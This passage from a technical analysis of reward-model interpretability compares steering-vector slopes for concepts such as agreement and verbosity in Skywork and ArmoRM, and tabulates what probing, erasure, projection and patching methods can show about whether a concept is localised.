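| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
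|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

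For a vector added just before the head, the slope divided by the cosine equals the length of w for every concept. If the vector is added before the final normalisation, this ratio is approximately the length of w divided by the normalising factor, which changes little when the added vector is small. Skywork's ratios are all about 2.9, as expected. A random direction with a cosine of 0.016 would also give a straight line, with a slope of about 0.05.

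Nadaf doesn't state which layer produced these curves, but the nearly constant ratio strongly suggests that it was the final layer, which is the library's default. A vector added in a middle layer passes through later attention blocks and MLPs, which could bend the curve or change its slope. The slope would then depend on how those layers process each direction, so there would be no reason for six concepts to share the same ratio.

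ArmoRM's ratios vary by a factor of about two, probably because the cosines use an averaged head while the real one changes with the prompt. This variation is no more informative about localisation than Skywork's constant ratio. Repeating the test in a middle layer would at least show how later layers respond to the concept's direction.

### What each method can establish

In the comparison below, an effect counts as having disappeared only if it is gone in individual pairs as well as on average, and also in examples from a new writer. A concept counts as localised only relative to the layer and set of directions tested.

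| Method | What it can establish | Result that favours "localised" | Result that favours "distributed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The concept is readable at that layer | None, since a single probe can also read a distributed concept | None, since a failed probe may only mean that the concept is not linearly readable |
| Exact linear erasure | Whether the reward depends on a difference between average hidden states | The effect disappears in every pair, although erasure guarantees only equal averages | The average gap disappears, but hedged and direct responses, for example, still rank differently |
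| Projection in a middle layer | Whether the reward needs the removed directions | One or a few directions end the effect in prose, code and lists | The effect shrinks gradually as more directions go |
| Patching whole blocks, both ways | Which blocks are necessary or sufficient for a preference | One block has nearly the full effect in both directions | Many blocks have small effects in both directions, or several are each sufficient but none is necessary |
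| Patching along a learned direction | Whether one direction can control the concept | It works on new pairs that also differ in other concepts, and still works without its disconnected part | Accurate swaps require many directions |
| Direct attribution | How much each block adds to the final reward gap | None, since a block can add a concept's effect after many earlier blocks have computed it | None, since many blocks can add to the gap along the same direction |
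| Adding a direction | Whether the direction can move the reward | None, since any direction that overlaps with w can do this | None, since a direction can have no effect when the concept is localised elsewhere |
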